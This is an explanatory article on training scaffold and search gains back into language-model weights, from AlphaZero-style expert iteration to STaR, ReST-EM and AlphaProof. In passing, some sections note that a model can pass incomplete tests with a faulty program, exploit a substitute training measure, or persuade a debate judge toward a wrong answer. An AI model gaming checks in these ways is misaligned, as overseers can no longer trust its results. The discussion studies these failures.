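# Distilling scaffolded and search-augmented behaviour back into model weights

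## What does it mean to train a scaffold's gains into a model?

Developers often get better answers from a large language model by placing it inside a scaffold, which is outside code that calls the model many times, gives it tools such as a web search or a code interpreter, and lets it try again after a failure. Distilling scaffolded behaviour means collecting these better answers and training the model on them, so that it needs less help from the scaffold. This can save money, since a scaffold can multiply the cost of every answer, but the larger appeal is that the process can be repeated. The trained model can go back into the scaffold, where it should produce better answers than before, and those answers can serve as the next round of training data. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal version as a loop in which the model and its answers keep improving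 each other without outside supervision. Researchers disagree about how close real systems come to this ideal.

### Weights and scaffolds

A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned, and a large model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network, and training as repeatedly adjusting those strengths on examples. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this randomness, the model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

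Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, and the model has no record of earlier questions unless someone puts that record into its input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a model in this bare condition a "stateless text-completion engine". A scaffold supplies the missing state. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) defines a scaffold as something that keeps the model fixed, calls it repeatedly, maintains state between the calls and chooses later queries based on earlier answers. Many papers call the same thing a "harness".

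*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides a scaffold into eight components. Two of them, sandboxing and permission rules, mostly limit what the model may do. The other six add something it lacks: planning, memory, tools, standing instructions, output checks, and a runtime that handles retries and time limits. For example, a model repairing a bug without a scaffold reads the bug report and writes a patch in a single attempt. With a scaffold, it can open the relevant files, write a patch, see the test results, and revise. The scaffold can also collect eight independent patches and submit one that passes. Some of the benefit comes from selecting an attempt that happened to succeed, and some comes from information the model did not have before, such as the error message. There is no reason to expect both kinds of benefit to transfer equally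 well into the weights.

A scaffold's effect can be large. Gertler and colleagues report that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, solved 2.7% of the real software bugs in a test called SWE-bench Lite under an early scaffold that mainly retrieved relevant text, and 28.3% under a later, optimised one. They also cite a model that produced a broken computer game in 20 minutes for $9, then a working one from the same prompt in 6 hours for $200 when it ran inside a fuller scaffold with several agents. A developer who could train the model to match the second result on its own would not have to pay $200 each time.

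Unless a scaffold's gains are trained into the model, they stay outside its weights, and removing the scaffold returns the score to where it was. For example, a good patch fixes one bug but doesn't change the network that wrote it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) says that refined outputs "evaporate when the episode ends". A scaffold can carry notes, skill files or better instructions from one job to the next. The paper counts these as gains that accumulate, but they are stored in files, so a copy of the model without those files has none of them.

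*SIA* (2026), a paper on systems that revise both scaffold and weights, describes the scaffold as shaping how the agent searches and weight updates as changing what the model knows. This division is a little too simple, because training can also instil search habits, such as checking a result or giving up on an approach that isn't working. Those habits are much of what people hope to distil.

### The four steps of a cycle

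1. Amplify. Run the model inside the scaffold on a large set of problems and record what comes out. The model together with its help is the teacher.
2. Select. Throw away the bad outputs. Whatever makes this judgement is the verifier: a proof checker, a set of unit tests, a list of reference answers, or a model that grades the work.
3. Train. Adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the surviving outputs with less help than the teacher had. The adjusted model is the student.
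4. Repeat. Put the student into the scaffold and start again, preferably on new problems.

A cycle is one pass through amplification, selection and training. Builders of game-playing programs developed the same scheme early and called it expert iteration.

This differs from ordinary training because the student's input in step three doesn't match what the teacher had to work with. Suppose the teacher needed three failed patches and two error messages to reach a working patch. The trainer can pair the original bug report with the final patch and drop everything in between, but then the student has to do in one step what took the teacher several. Alternatively, the trainer can keep the whole trajectory, including the failures, and teach the student to write out the search. The student then has less to work out in a single step, but it generates many more tokens per answer, so part of the scaffold's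 running cost returns.

Step two deserves as much suspicion as step three. Chen and colleagues include the verifier in their definition of self-improvement because, they argue, "better" has no meaning until an evaluator defines it. A cycle with a poor verifier still produces a student, but one trained toward whatever the verifier accepts.

### Three ways to do the training

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a scaffold's gains into a model. It adjusts the weights so that the model gives each token in a finished text a higher probability, given the problem and the tokens before it. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(token | problem, earlier tokens). When the texts are outputs that a verifier accepted from many samples, researchers call the procedure rejection sampling fine-tuning.

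In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, so it needs no finished text to copy. The algorithm makes the tokens of well-rewarded attempts more likely and those of poorly rewarded attempts less likely. When a mechanical check supplies the reward, as it can in mathematics and programming, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It is similar to rejection sampling fine-tuning, which also makes successful attempts more likely. Unlike that method, reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely, and it usually draws fresh attempts as the weights change, so that the model keeps training on data from its current behaviour (on-policy data).

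In the narrow sense, distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, the student learns to give them the same probabilities. According to *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), the advantage is that this guides the student on alternative outputs, which a single target answer cannot do. With a scaffolded teacher, the training objective is the distance between the teacher's next-token probabilities given the problem plus the help and the student's given the problem alone. Scaffold distillation is distillation in a wider sense, which covers any training of a student on a teacher's outputs.

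The teacher in distillation is usually a bigger and more powerful model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it requires a teacher that already exists. But the teacher can also be the student's own model with a scaffold, so even the strongest model in the world can have a teacher stronger than itself. Adding the scaffold to the trained student then creates a new teacher for the next cycle. The student may still be unable to learn what the teacher does, and each new teacher may not be much better than the last.

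### What repeated attempts can find

The simplest scaffold makes k independent attempts at a problem and uses a verifier to choose one. With a perfect verifier, its score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the scaffold succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

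Two models can score the same with one attempt per problem but gain different amounts from repeated attempts. Suppose one model solves every problem with probability 0.3 per attempt, and another always solves the same 30% of problems and never solves the rest. Both average 30% with one attempt. With eight independent attempts and a perfect verifier, the first model's score rises to 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%, while the second stays at 30% however many attempts it gets.

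Training can only use the solutions that sampling finds, so the two models provide very different training data. With the uniformly unreliable model, the verifier picks out a correct solution to 94% of the problems, and a student that learned to produce those solutions at the first attempt would more than triple its score. With the all-or-nothing model, the verifier picks out solutions only to problems that the model already solves every time, so a student would learn almost nothing from them.

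Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a model's chance of success per attempt is 0.9 on a fifth of the problems, 0.5 on another fifth, 0.1 on another, and zero on the remaining two fifths. One attempt again scores 30%. Eight attempts score 51% and sixty-four score 60%, which is the limit because the model can't solve the other 40% however many times it tries. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) uses the plateau of this curve at large k, the number of attempts, as a working definition of what a model can reach by sampling. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, eight tries will all fail about 92% of the time, so an experimenter who stopped at eight would usually take the problem for impossible.

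The rule has two qualifications. First, it limits the training data, but a student may still apply what it learned from solved problems to problems that nobody sampled successfully. Second, most scaffolds do more than resample. An error message or a retrieved document changes the model's input, which changes p, so a problem the model has no chance of solving unaided may have a fair chance with help. The teacher can then find solutions that the bare model can't, but the trainer can still use only the solutions the teacher actually found.

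The harm from an imperfect verifier depends on how the model's errors are spread across problems. In eight attempts at a problem, the uniformly unreliable model gives on average 2.4 right answers and 5.6 wrong ones. If the verifier accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten, it keeps 0.56 of the wrong ones, so about 19% of the kept data is wrong. The all-or-nothing model produces the same 19% overall, but all of its wrong solutions are for problems it cannot solve, so the hardest problems in the training set have no correct solutions to outweigh the wrong ones.

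### Scaffold gain, retained share and compounding

Three scores are enough to describe one cycle. Say a model scores 40 alone and 60 with a scaffold. The scaffold gain is 20 points. After training, the student scores 55 without the scaffold. It has kept 15 of the 20 points, and the retained share is 75%:

retained share = (student alone − original alone) ÷ (original with scaffold − original alone)

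The fourth score, from running the student inside the scaffold, shows how much gain is left to distil. If the scaffold now raises the student from 55 to 70, another cycle has 15 points to distil. If the student still reaches only 60 with the scaffold, further cycles can add at most 5 points.

After training, the scaffold could help the model either more or less than it did before. A better model may make better use of the same help, by writing better queries and spotting more of its own mistakes. But if the model has learned to do the scaffold's work itself, the scaffold has less to add. For example, checking an answer helps little when the model already gets it right the first time.

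If the scaffolded score stays at 60, distillation has produced a one-time gain, perhaps over several cycles. If the scaffolded score keeps rising but each cycle adds less than the one before, the total gain converges in the case below. Gains compound only if the trained model makes the next cycle's improvement at least as large as the last. The example's scaffolded score of 70 is too low for that, because with a scaffold gain of 15 points and a retained share of 75%, the second cycle adds about 11 points, compared with 15 in the first. To match the first cycle, the scaffold would have to raise the student's score to 75.

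Here are the student's scores without the scaffold, with a retained share of 75% throughout:

| Completed cycles | One-time gain (scaffolded score stays at 60) | Converging series (each scaffold gain is 75% of the last) | Compounding (scaffold gain stays at 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 59 | 66 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 75 | 85 |

The rows for zero and one are identical in all three columns, so a single successful round of distillation is no evidence of a loop. Explaining why a real system would follow one column rather than another requires the mathematics of repeated cycles. Strozzi uses the word "compounding" more strictly, only for gains that accelerate from round to round or for a student that solves problems beyond the original model's reach even at large k.

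Percentages also mislead near the top of the scale. No score can pass 100, so gains on a fixed test must eventually shrink, including those in the last column of the table. To compare kinds of task that start at different scores, Strozzi divides each gain by the number of points that were left to gain. In the converging column, going from 40 to 55 closes a quarter of the remaining 60 points, and going from 55 to 66 closes about a quarter of the remaining 45. The gains are shrinking in points but holding steady as a share of the points remaining, and only a harder test could settle which description is more useful.

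The other difficulty is noise. On a test of 200 problems, each of these scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points from chance alone, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 5. A first gain of 20 points is well above that, but a leftover gain of 5 points is no larger than the error. This is a problem because the later, smaller gains are needed to distinguish a converging series from a loop that compounds.

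## Where does the idea come from, and why did it work in board games?

Telling whether a loop compounds or levels off takes many cycles, and game-playing programs have run hundreds. In 2017 two groups independently trained a neural network to imitate a search that the same network was guiding. Anthony, Tian and Barber called the method expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and tested it on the board game Hex. DeepMind used essentially the same method to build AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go without training on human games.

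The scaffold in both cases is Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead from the current position. The program simulates thousands of continuations, favoring moves that have gone well so far, and then plays the move it has tried most often. Without a network, the search starts by treating every legal move as equally promising and evaluates a position by playing random moves from there to the end of the game. A network can improve both steps by suggesting which moves to try first and estimating who is winning.

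### Expert iteration in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Anthony and colleagues call the network the apprentice and the search the expert, which correspond to the student and the teacher. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position, and the program records how often the search tried each move.
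3. A new apprentice learns to predict those records from the position alone.
4. The new apprentice guides the next search, which makes a stronger expert.

The experiment started with a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move and used no network. After training on about 400,000 of the search's decisions, an apprentice network won 87 of 162 games against it, so the retained share was about 100%. Adding the apprentice to the search produced a combination that beat the original search in 97% of games, whereas doubling the number of simulations without a network gave a win rate of only 56%. Searching therefore still helped after the first distillation, and searching with the apprentice produced a much better teacher.

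Two training choices made the apprentice stronger. The first was to train it on the share of simulations each move received, whereas earlier work had used only the move the search finally chose. Networks trained in these two ways predicted the search's choice about equally often, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games). This is probably because two equally good moves receive similar shares, so training penalises the network little for confusing them and focuses more on preventing serious mistakes. The second choice was to collect more positions from the apprentice's own games, so that it learned what to do in the situations it actually reached. The extra data added another 120 points.

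According to Anthony and colleagues, how fast such a loop improves depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice and how close the next apprentice comes to the expert. For language models, these quantities are called the scaffold gain and the retained share. In longer runs, later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and its learning curve had not yet flattened.

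### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero used roughly 100,000 times as much training computation as the Hex program. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its single network, which takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

Before every move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts from the current board and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

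score = Q + c × P × √(total visits to all moves from this position) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant. The second part of the score is large for moves that have a high P but that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so P matters less and Q matters more. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network estimates that position's value, and the program averages the estimate into Q for every move along the path.

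The visit counts then become the training target for the move probabilities. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search visits them 400, 1,100 and 100 times. The target is 25%, 69% and 6%, so training moves probability from the first move to the second. The target for the value output is the result of the game, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Both targets enter one loss, which training reduces:

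loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large weights

Here v is the network's value estimate, and π and p are the move probabilities from the search and the network, respectively. The middle term is distillation in the narrow sense. The first term, which has no counterpart in pure imitation, trains the network to predict who actually won, a result the search cannot get wrong.

In each round, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself. A newly trained network replaced it only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games. The loop can be stable without this check, since Anthony and colleagues did not use it in Hex, and neither did DeepMind's next program.

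After three days of training on 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on moves by human experts. It predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero played better than it within 24 hours of training. A network trained on a fixed collection of human games can learn only from what is in it, whereas AlphaGo Zero became "its own teacher" (DeepMind, 2017), learning from games that got better as it improved.

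*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and lost no games in a 100-game match against it. Amplification took far more compute than distillation, with 5,000 chips generating games and 64 newer ones training the networks. The algorithm was general, but each game needed its own network trained from scratch.

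### What the raw network could do

Silver and colleagues also ran AlphaGo Zero for 40 days with a larger network and 29 million games, which is more than a thousand rounds at 25,000 games each. They then rated the finished network with and without its search:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
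| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but started from human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone came within 89 rating points of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier champion-beating program that ran its search on 176 graphics processors. With a gap of that size, the weaker player wins a little over a third of the games. Training had therefore made a single network, choosing moves without any lookahead, about as strong as the earlier program was with a large search.

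But without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the raw network would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program, though nobody could check this by playing. The gap overstates how far the network was behind the search it was trained to imitate, because those searches took about 0.4 seconds per move, while the rated program had 5 seconds.

Even so, the loop didn't make the scaffold unnecessary. A search can use its computation on the current position, including a new tactical sequence, while the raw network uses the same amount of computation for every position. The loop also depends on this gap between the search and the network, because a network that already predicted its search perfectly would learn nothing from it. This result is discouraging for developers who expect repeated distillation to let them discard the scaffold, but good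 news for those who mainly want a stronger system and will keep running the scaffold.

### The price of replacing search with training

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training is needed to replace search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style players on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied the amount of search during play. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation let a player reach the same rating with about 15 times less computation during play. This held until the search was down to a single node, where the player relied on its network alone.

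For example, a player that needed to search 225 nodes could manage with 15 after ten times the training, and with one after a hundred times, if the compute per node stayed the same. Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how much the player will be used. The first tenfold increase adds nine times the original training compute and cuts the compute used in play by fourteen fifteenths, so it reduces the total only if play with the 225-node search would have used more than about 9.6 times the original training compute. A program that plays only a few matches should therefore rely on search, while more training is probably worthwhile for one that serves millions of users.

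Jones was surprised that the rate was so close to even, because he had expected a given improvement to take much less computation during play than during training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

He also found that strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training computation, until the players reached perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. The loop was self-reinforcing in that each cycle gave the next a better player to start from, without new human data, but another 500 points still took ten times as much computation. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so equal steps in rating multiply the odds of winning by the same factor. A player trained with twice the computation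 wins about two games in three against its former self, which means its odds roughly double too. Measured by odds, returns were about proportional to computation and did not accelerate.

### Iterated amplification

Most questions people ask a language model have no search algorithm that reliably improves on the first answer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed using a person in place of the search algorithm. In his October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he treated tree search as one example of a wider pattern, in which many calls to a weak model produce a better decision than a single call, and the model then learns to make that decision directly. Outside games, he suggested, the calls could be used to break a question into parts or to think about it for longer.

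*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a training procedure called iterated amplification. A person receives a question, asks copies of the model subquestions, and combines their answers. The person and the copies together are the teacher. The model learns to predict the teacher's final answer from the original question alone, and the next round uses copies of the improved model.

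At the start the model answers at random, so the person ignores it and the model learns to answer only the questions the person can answer unaided. Once it can handle those, the person can split slightly harder questions into easy parts. The training data contain the question and the final answer but not the split, so the model can find its own way to the answer. If the process works, one model ends up approximating the output of an enormous team. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, gives the example of a personal assistant that has one copy of itself schedule meetings, another order lunch and another balance a client's budget. The same post says that AlphaGo Zero's network achieved performance "comparable" to its search. Judging by the ratings, that overstates the network's performance, and a language model might well lag behind its team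 in the same way.

Iterated amplification differs from expert iteration mainly in having no external measure of success, such as winning a game. How the person divides the question and combines the pieces entirely determines what counts as a good answer. Christiano wanted to avoid relying on an external measure because many important tasks, such as designing a city's transit system, are too big for one person to judge, and a model trained on an easier substitute measure may learn to exploit it. The plan also depends on every round preserving the person's aims, which greater capability doesn't guarantee.

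### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the procedure on five small algorithmic tasks. One was to find where a given item ends up after k applications of a permutation (a fixed reordering) of 64 items, for k up to 63. The others were to evaluate a chain of variable assignments, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find which labelled tree a point belongs to.

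The permutation task shows how a model can learn to handle more and more applications of a permutation. To apply the permutation 2k times, the procedure asks the model for the result of k applications, then asks it to apply k more from there. The procedure can work out two or three applications without the model by looking up single steps. Once the model has learned these, the procedure can use it to answer questions about four to seven applications, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to sixty-three. This covers the whole range in five levels.

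The model learned these tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It also needed much less expert input. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples, while iterated amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits the questions, depending on the task. A second network learned to imitate that procedure and did the rest of the splitting.

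Still, the model was always less accurate than the team it was imitating, and the team was slightly less accurate on each level than the model was on the level below. This is expected when an answer depends on several earlier answers all being right. If the model were right 99% of the time on the lowest level of the permutation task and nothing corrected its errors, two calls per level would reduce accuracy to about 85% by the fifth level, even with perfect imitation. The 2018 models avoided such a decline by becoming very accurate on the easy levels as training went on. On a task where a model stays at 90% on the lowest level, the same calculation gives about 19% by the fifth.

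A hand-written algorithm, rather than a person, split the questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments therefore don't show whether people can usefully divide interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate such messy divisions. The tasks also had known answers, which made the results easy to check, but the method was meant for tasks without known answers. The experimenters chose a set of questions that already covered all the subquestions, whereas in a realistic case a designer would have to ensure this coverage. The procedure had no external reward, but it always received correct answers from outside the model to the most basic questions, such as where one application of the permutation sends an item. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei describe the work as preliminary and say that later versions will probably include feedback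 from humans.

### What games have that language tasks may lack

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero no human games to learn from, but they did give it the exact rules of Go: the legal moves in every position, the board that results from each move, and the way to score a finished game. The search could therefore compute exactly where any line of play led, then return to an earlier position and try another. They say the approach is most directly suited to zero-sum games in which both players can see the full state of the game.

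Some language tasks come close to this. An interpreter executes a program by exact rules, and a developer can usually restore a test environment after a failed attempt. A proof checker for formal mathematics is as strict as the rules of Go. But no comparable rules determine how a customer will respond to an email, and an agent can't unsend it to try another version. Even in an ordinary chain of reasoning, the model has to judge whether each step follows, so a longer search may just build on a mistake.

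Every game also ends with a result that takes no extra work to obtain and is correct by definition. A commenter on Christiano's 2017 post pointed out that someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both players play badly. This gives a beginner something to learn from. A language model gets nothing comparable from a problem it never solves, and a weak model may fail most of the problems that would teach it the most. In the same discussion, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the experiments.

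Programs are also easy to check, but the checks are less reliable. Winning is the aim of a game, whereas passing a set of tests is only evidence that a program works, and a model can pass incomplete tests with a faulty program. Legal advice or a research plan may produce no result for months, and people may then disagree about it. The lack of a reliable check is probably the hardest of these differences to remove, because better search can't make up for an unreliable verifier.

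Self-play also adjusts the difficulty automatically. As the player improves, so does its opponent, so the games stay close and keep producing information until the player nears perfect play. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't adjust. The model solves more of them each cycle, until those left are either too hard to produce any solutions or too few to teach it much, so somebody has to keep supplying harder problems with trustworthy ways to check the answers. An opponent isn't strictly necessary, since DeepMind's later program MuZero used a similar cycle on single-player video games, but those games still supplied a score. Christiano and colleagues compare their scheme with debate, a proposal to train models by having them argue against each other. Debate would give a language model an opponent that improves along with it, but a judge would still have to decide who won and can be persuaded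 to choose the wrong answer.

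## How does a language model learn from its own checked solutions?

When a question has a known answer, a program can check a language model's attempts against it and discard the wrong ones, even if the answer comes with no explanation of how to reach it. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this check in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), a training loop for step-by-step reasoning inspired by expert iteration.

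### STaR

The loop needs a language model, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten worked examples that show how to reason in writing before answering. One cycle has four steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a question, then writes a rationale (its reasoning in words) and an answer.
2. If the answer is right, the program keeps the rationale.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in its prompt as a hint. If the new rationale reaches that answer, the program keeps it but removes the hint from the training example.
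4. The trainer goes back to the original model, to limit overfitting, and fine-tunes it on everything the program kept. The resulting model starts the next cycle.

The hints are there because the loop otherwise stalls on the questions that the model always gets wrong.

Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Its accuracy at adding two-digit numbers rose from under 1% to 32% after one cycle. After 16 cycles it got 89.5% of sums right on numbers of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on sums without any working. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 72.5%, compared with 36.6% for the original model with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% for GPT-J trained to give answers directly. GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after direct training. The method helped much less with grade-school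 word problems, where the score rose from 3.1% to 10.7%. The hints contributed rationales for only 0.5% of the training questions there.

Only the final answer is checked, so bad reasoning that reaches a right answer goes into the training data. On a test with five options, a model that guesses is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling with more randomness in place of hints, but this produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working became nonsense. The model also needs some ability to begin with. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't start improving this way even on addition.

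### What filtering does to the probabilities

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model responds to problem x with solution y. Let c(y) be 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 if it doesn't. The model's success rate on the problem is then

p = Σ π(y|x) c(y), summed over all possible solutions y

If the trainer draws many samples and deletes the rejected ones, each solution's share of what remains is

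q(y|x) = π(y|x) c(y) ÷ p

Fine-tuning on the remaining samples minimises −Σ q(y|x) log π_new(y|x), where q is the distribution of those samples and π_new is the student. This sum equals a constant plus the KL divergence from q to π_new, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. So a student that fitted the data perfectly would give every solution the same probability as q does.

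Suppose the model writes one correct solution 20% of the time, another correct solution 10% of the time, and wrong solutions the other 70%. Filtering out the wrong solutions changes these figures to 67%, 33% and zero. A student that fit the filtered data perfectly would never fail the problem again. But the first solution would still be twice as likely as the second, and a correct solution that the model never writes would still have a probability of zero. Real students fit the data less well, because the same weights have to serve thousands of problems. The derivation also doesn't cover problems outside the training set, which are the ones people care about.

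Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, derived a similar method, ReST-EM, from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for fitting a model with a hidden quantity. Here the hidden quantity is the solution, and success is what the trainer wants to observe. For any q that includes only accepted solutions,

log p_new ≥ −KL(q, π_new)

For the old model, the two sides of the inequality are equal when q is the filtered distribution, so finding that distribution is the expectation step. Training is the maximisation step. It reduces the KL divergence, which raises the lower bound on log p_new above the old log p. The success rate should therefore never fall from one cycle to the next, though this holds only for an average over the training problems and only with enough samples to estimate q well.

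The weight given to each problem also matters. With 32 samples per problem, one the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct solutions, while one it solves 5% of the time yields one or two. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate.

Filtered training is also close to the simplest form of reinforcement learning. With a reward of 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one, the expected reward is p. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest, is

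∇p = the average, over sampled solutions y, of c(y) ∇ log π(y|x)

Rejected samples contribute nothing, as if the trainer had deleted them. If the trainer keeps every accepted sample, the first training step of a cycle is therefore the same in both methods. After that the methods differ, because ReST-EM keeps using the samples from the start of the cycle instead of drawing fresh ones. This makes ReST-EM easier to run on very large models, because sampling and training can happen separately.

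STaR's hints don't fit this derivation. Once a model has seen the answer, it samples solutions from a different distribution, so the student can learn reasoning that the model would almost never write unaided. Hints are meant to make this possible, but ReST-EM doesn't use them. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that hints greatly increased the number of solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning.

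### How many cycles helped

Singh and colleagues ran ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. On MATH, the largest model scored 41.0% on test problems after two cycles and 41.9% after three. Most of the improvement came in the first cycle. Repeating the cycle still helped, because a single cycle with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%.

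On APPS, the second cycle lowered the test score. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising with each cycle, so the likely cause is overfitting, where the model learns details specific to those problems. APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH, which would make overfitting worse. As in STaR, each cycle retrained the original model. When the experimenters instead continued training the previous cycle's model, the resulting model did about equally well on APPS but noticeably worse on HumanEval, a separate programming test.

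Singh and colleagues found that a model scored higher when trained on its own correct solutions than when trained on human ones. They compared the two on about 5,000 MATH problems, using one solution per problem and choosing the model's solution at random from its correct ones. They suggest that the model learns more easily from text that resembles what it already writes.

A scaffold still helped after training. When the largest trained model answered each MATH question 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 48.8%, compared with 41.9% for its single answers. The original model scored 44.0% with the same voting procedure, which was still higher than the trained model's single-answer score.

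ReST-EM discards wrong solutions. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), another method, V-STaR, uses both right and wrong solutions to train a second model as a verifier, and it improved accuracy by 4% to 17% on common mathematics and programming tests.

### Tree search as a source of solutions

Independent sampling is wasteful when a solution has many steps. If a proof needs ten steps and the model chooses a good one half the time, about one in a thousand complete attempts succeeds. If something can check each step, a tree search can retry from the last good one and finish the proof in about twenty attempted steps. Tree search can therefore supply training data for problems that independent sampling would almost never solve.

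rStar-Math, a 2025 system for mathematics problems, searches over solution steps and uses code to check them. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes its training as a loop that improves two models on data from the search: a policy model, which proposes steps, and a reward model, which scores them. After four rounds, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports, it scored 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on AIME, a harder competition. Both scores include search during the test, so they don't measure what the policy model could do alone. The code can also confirm that a calculation runs correctly without confirming that it was the right calculation to do.

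Formal proofs remove that weakness. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a program checks every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's counterpart to AlphaZero, which searches for proofs in Lean. Each position in the search is an unfinished proof, and each move is a tactic, a Lean command such as starting a proof by induction. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by co-author Julian Schrittwieser, explains that some tactics split a proof into several parts, all of which need proving, so the search values the split by its hardest part. Board games didn't need this addition. As with AlphaZero, the network learns from what its own search finds.

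The program also needed far more problems than mathematicians have written in Lean. According to a digest of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, a version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million Lean statements. A mistranslated problem can still be useful practice, because Lean checks the proof against the statement as translated.

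At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Google DeepMind (2024) combined it with a geometry program that solved a fourth, and the total score was equivalent to a silver medal. This is again a result for the whole system, because AlphaProof kept searching during the competition and also kept training on variations of the problem it was trying to solve. The result shows that the loop can produce a strong prover, but not that the prover can succeed without search. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* cites evidence that a simpler method, best-first search, can compete at sufficient scale. This method extends the most promising attempt, and a prover called BFS-Prover-V2 uses it over many rounds of training.

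### Shortening proofs with ProofOptimizer

Systems like these can produce proofs that are correct but very long. One Lean proof of a 2025 Olympiad problem runs to 4,357 lines. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights to shorten such proofs, starting from 145,000 proofs without any human examples of shortening.

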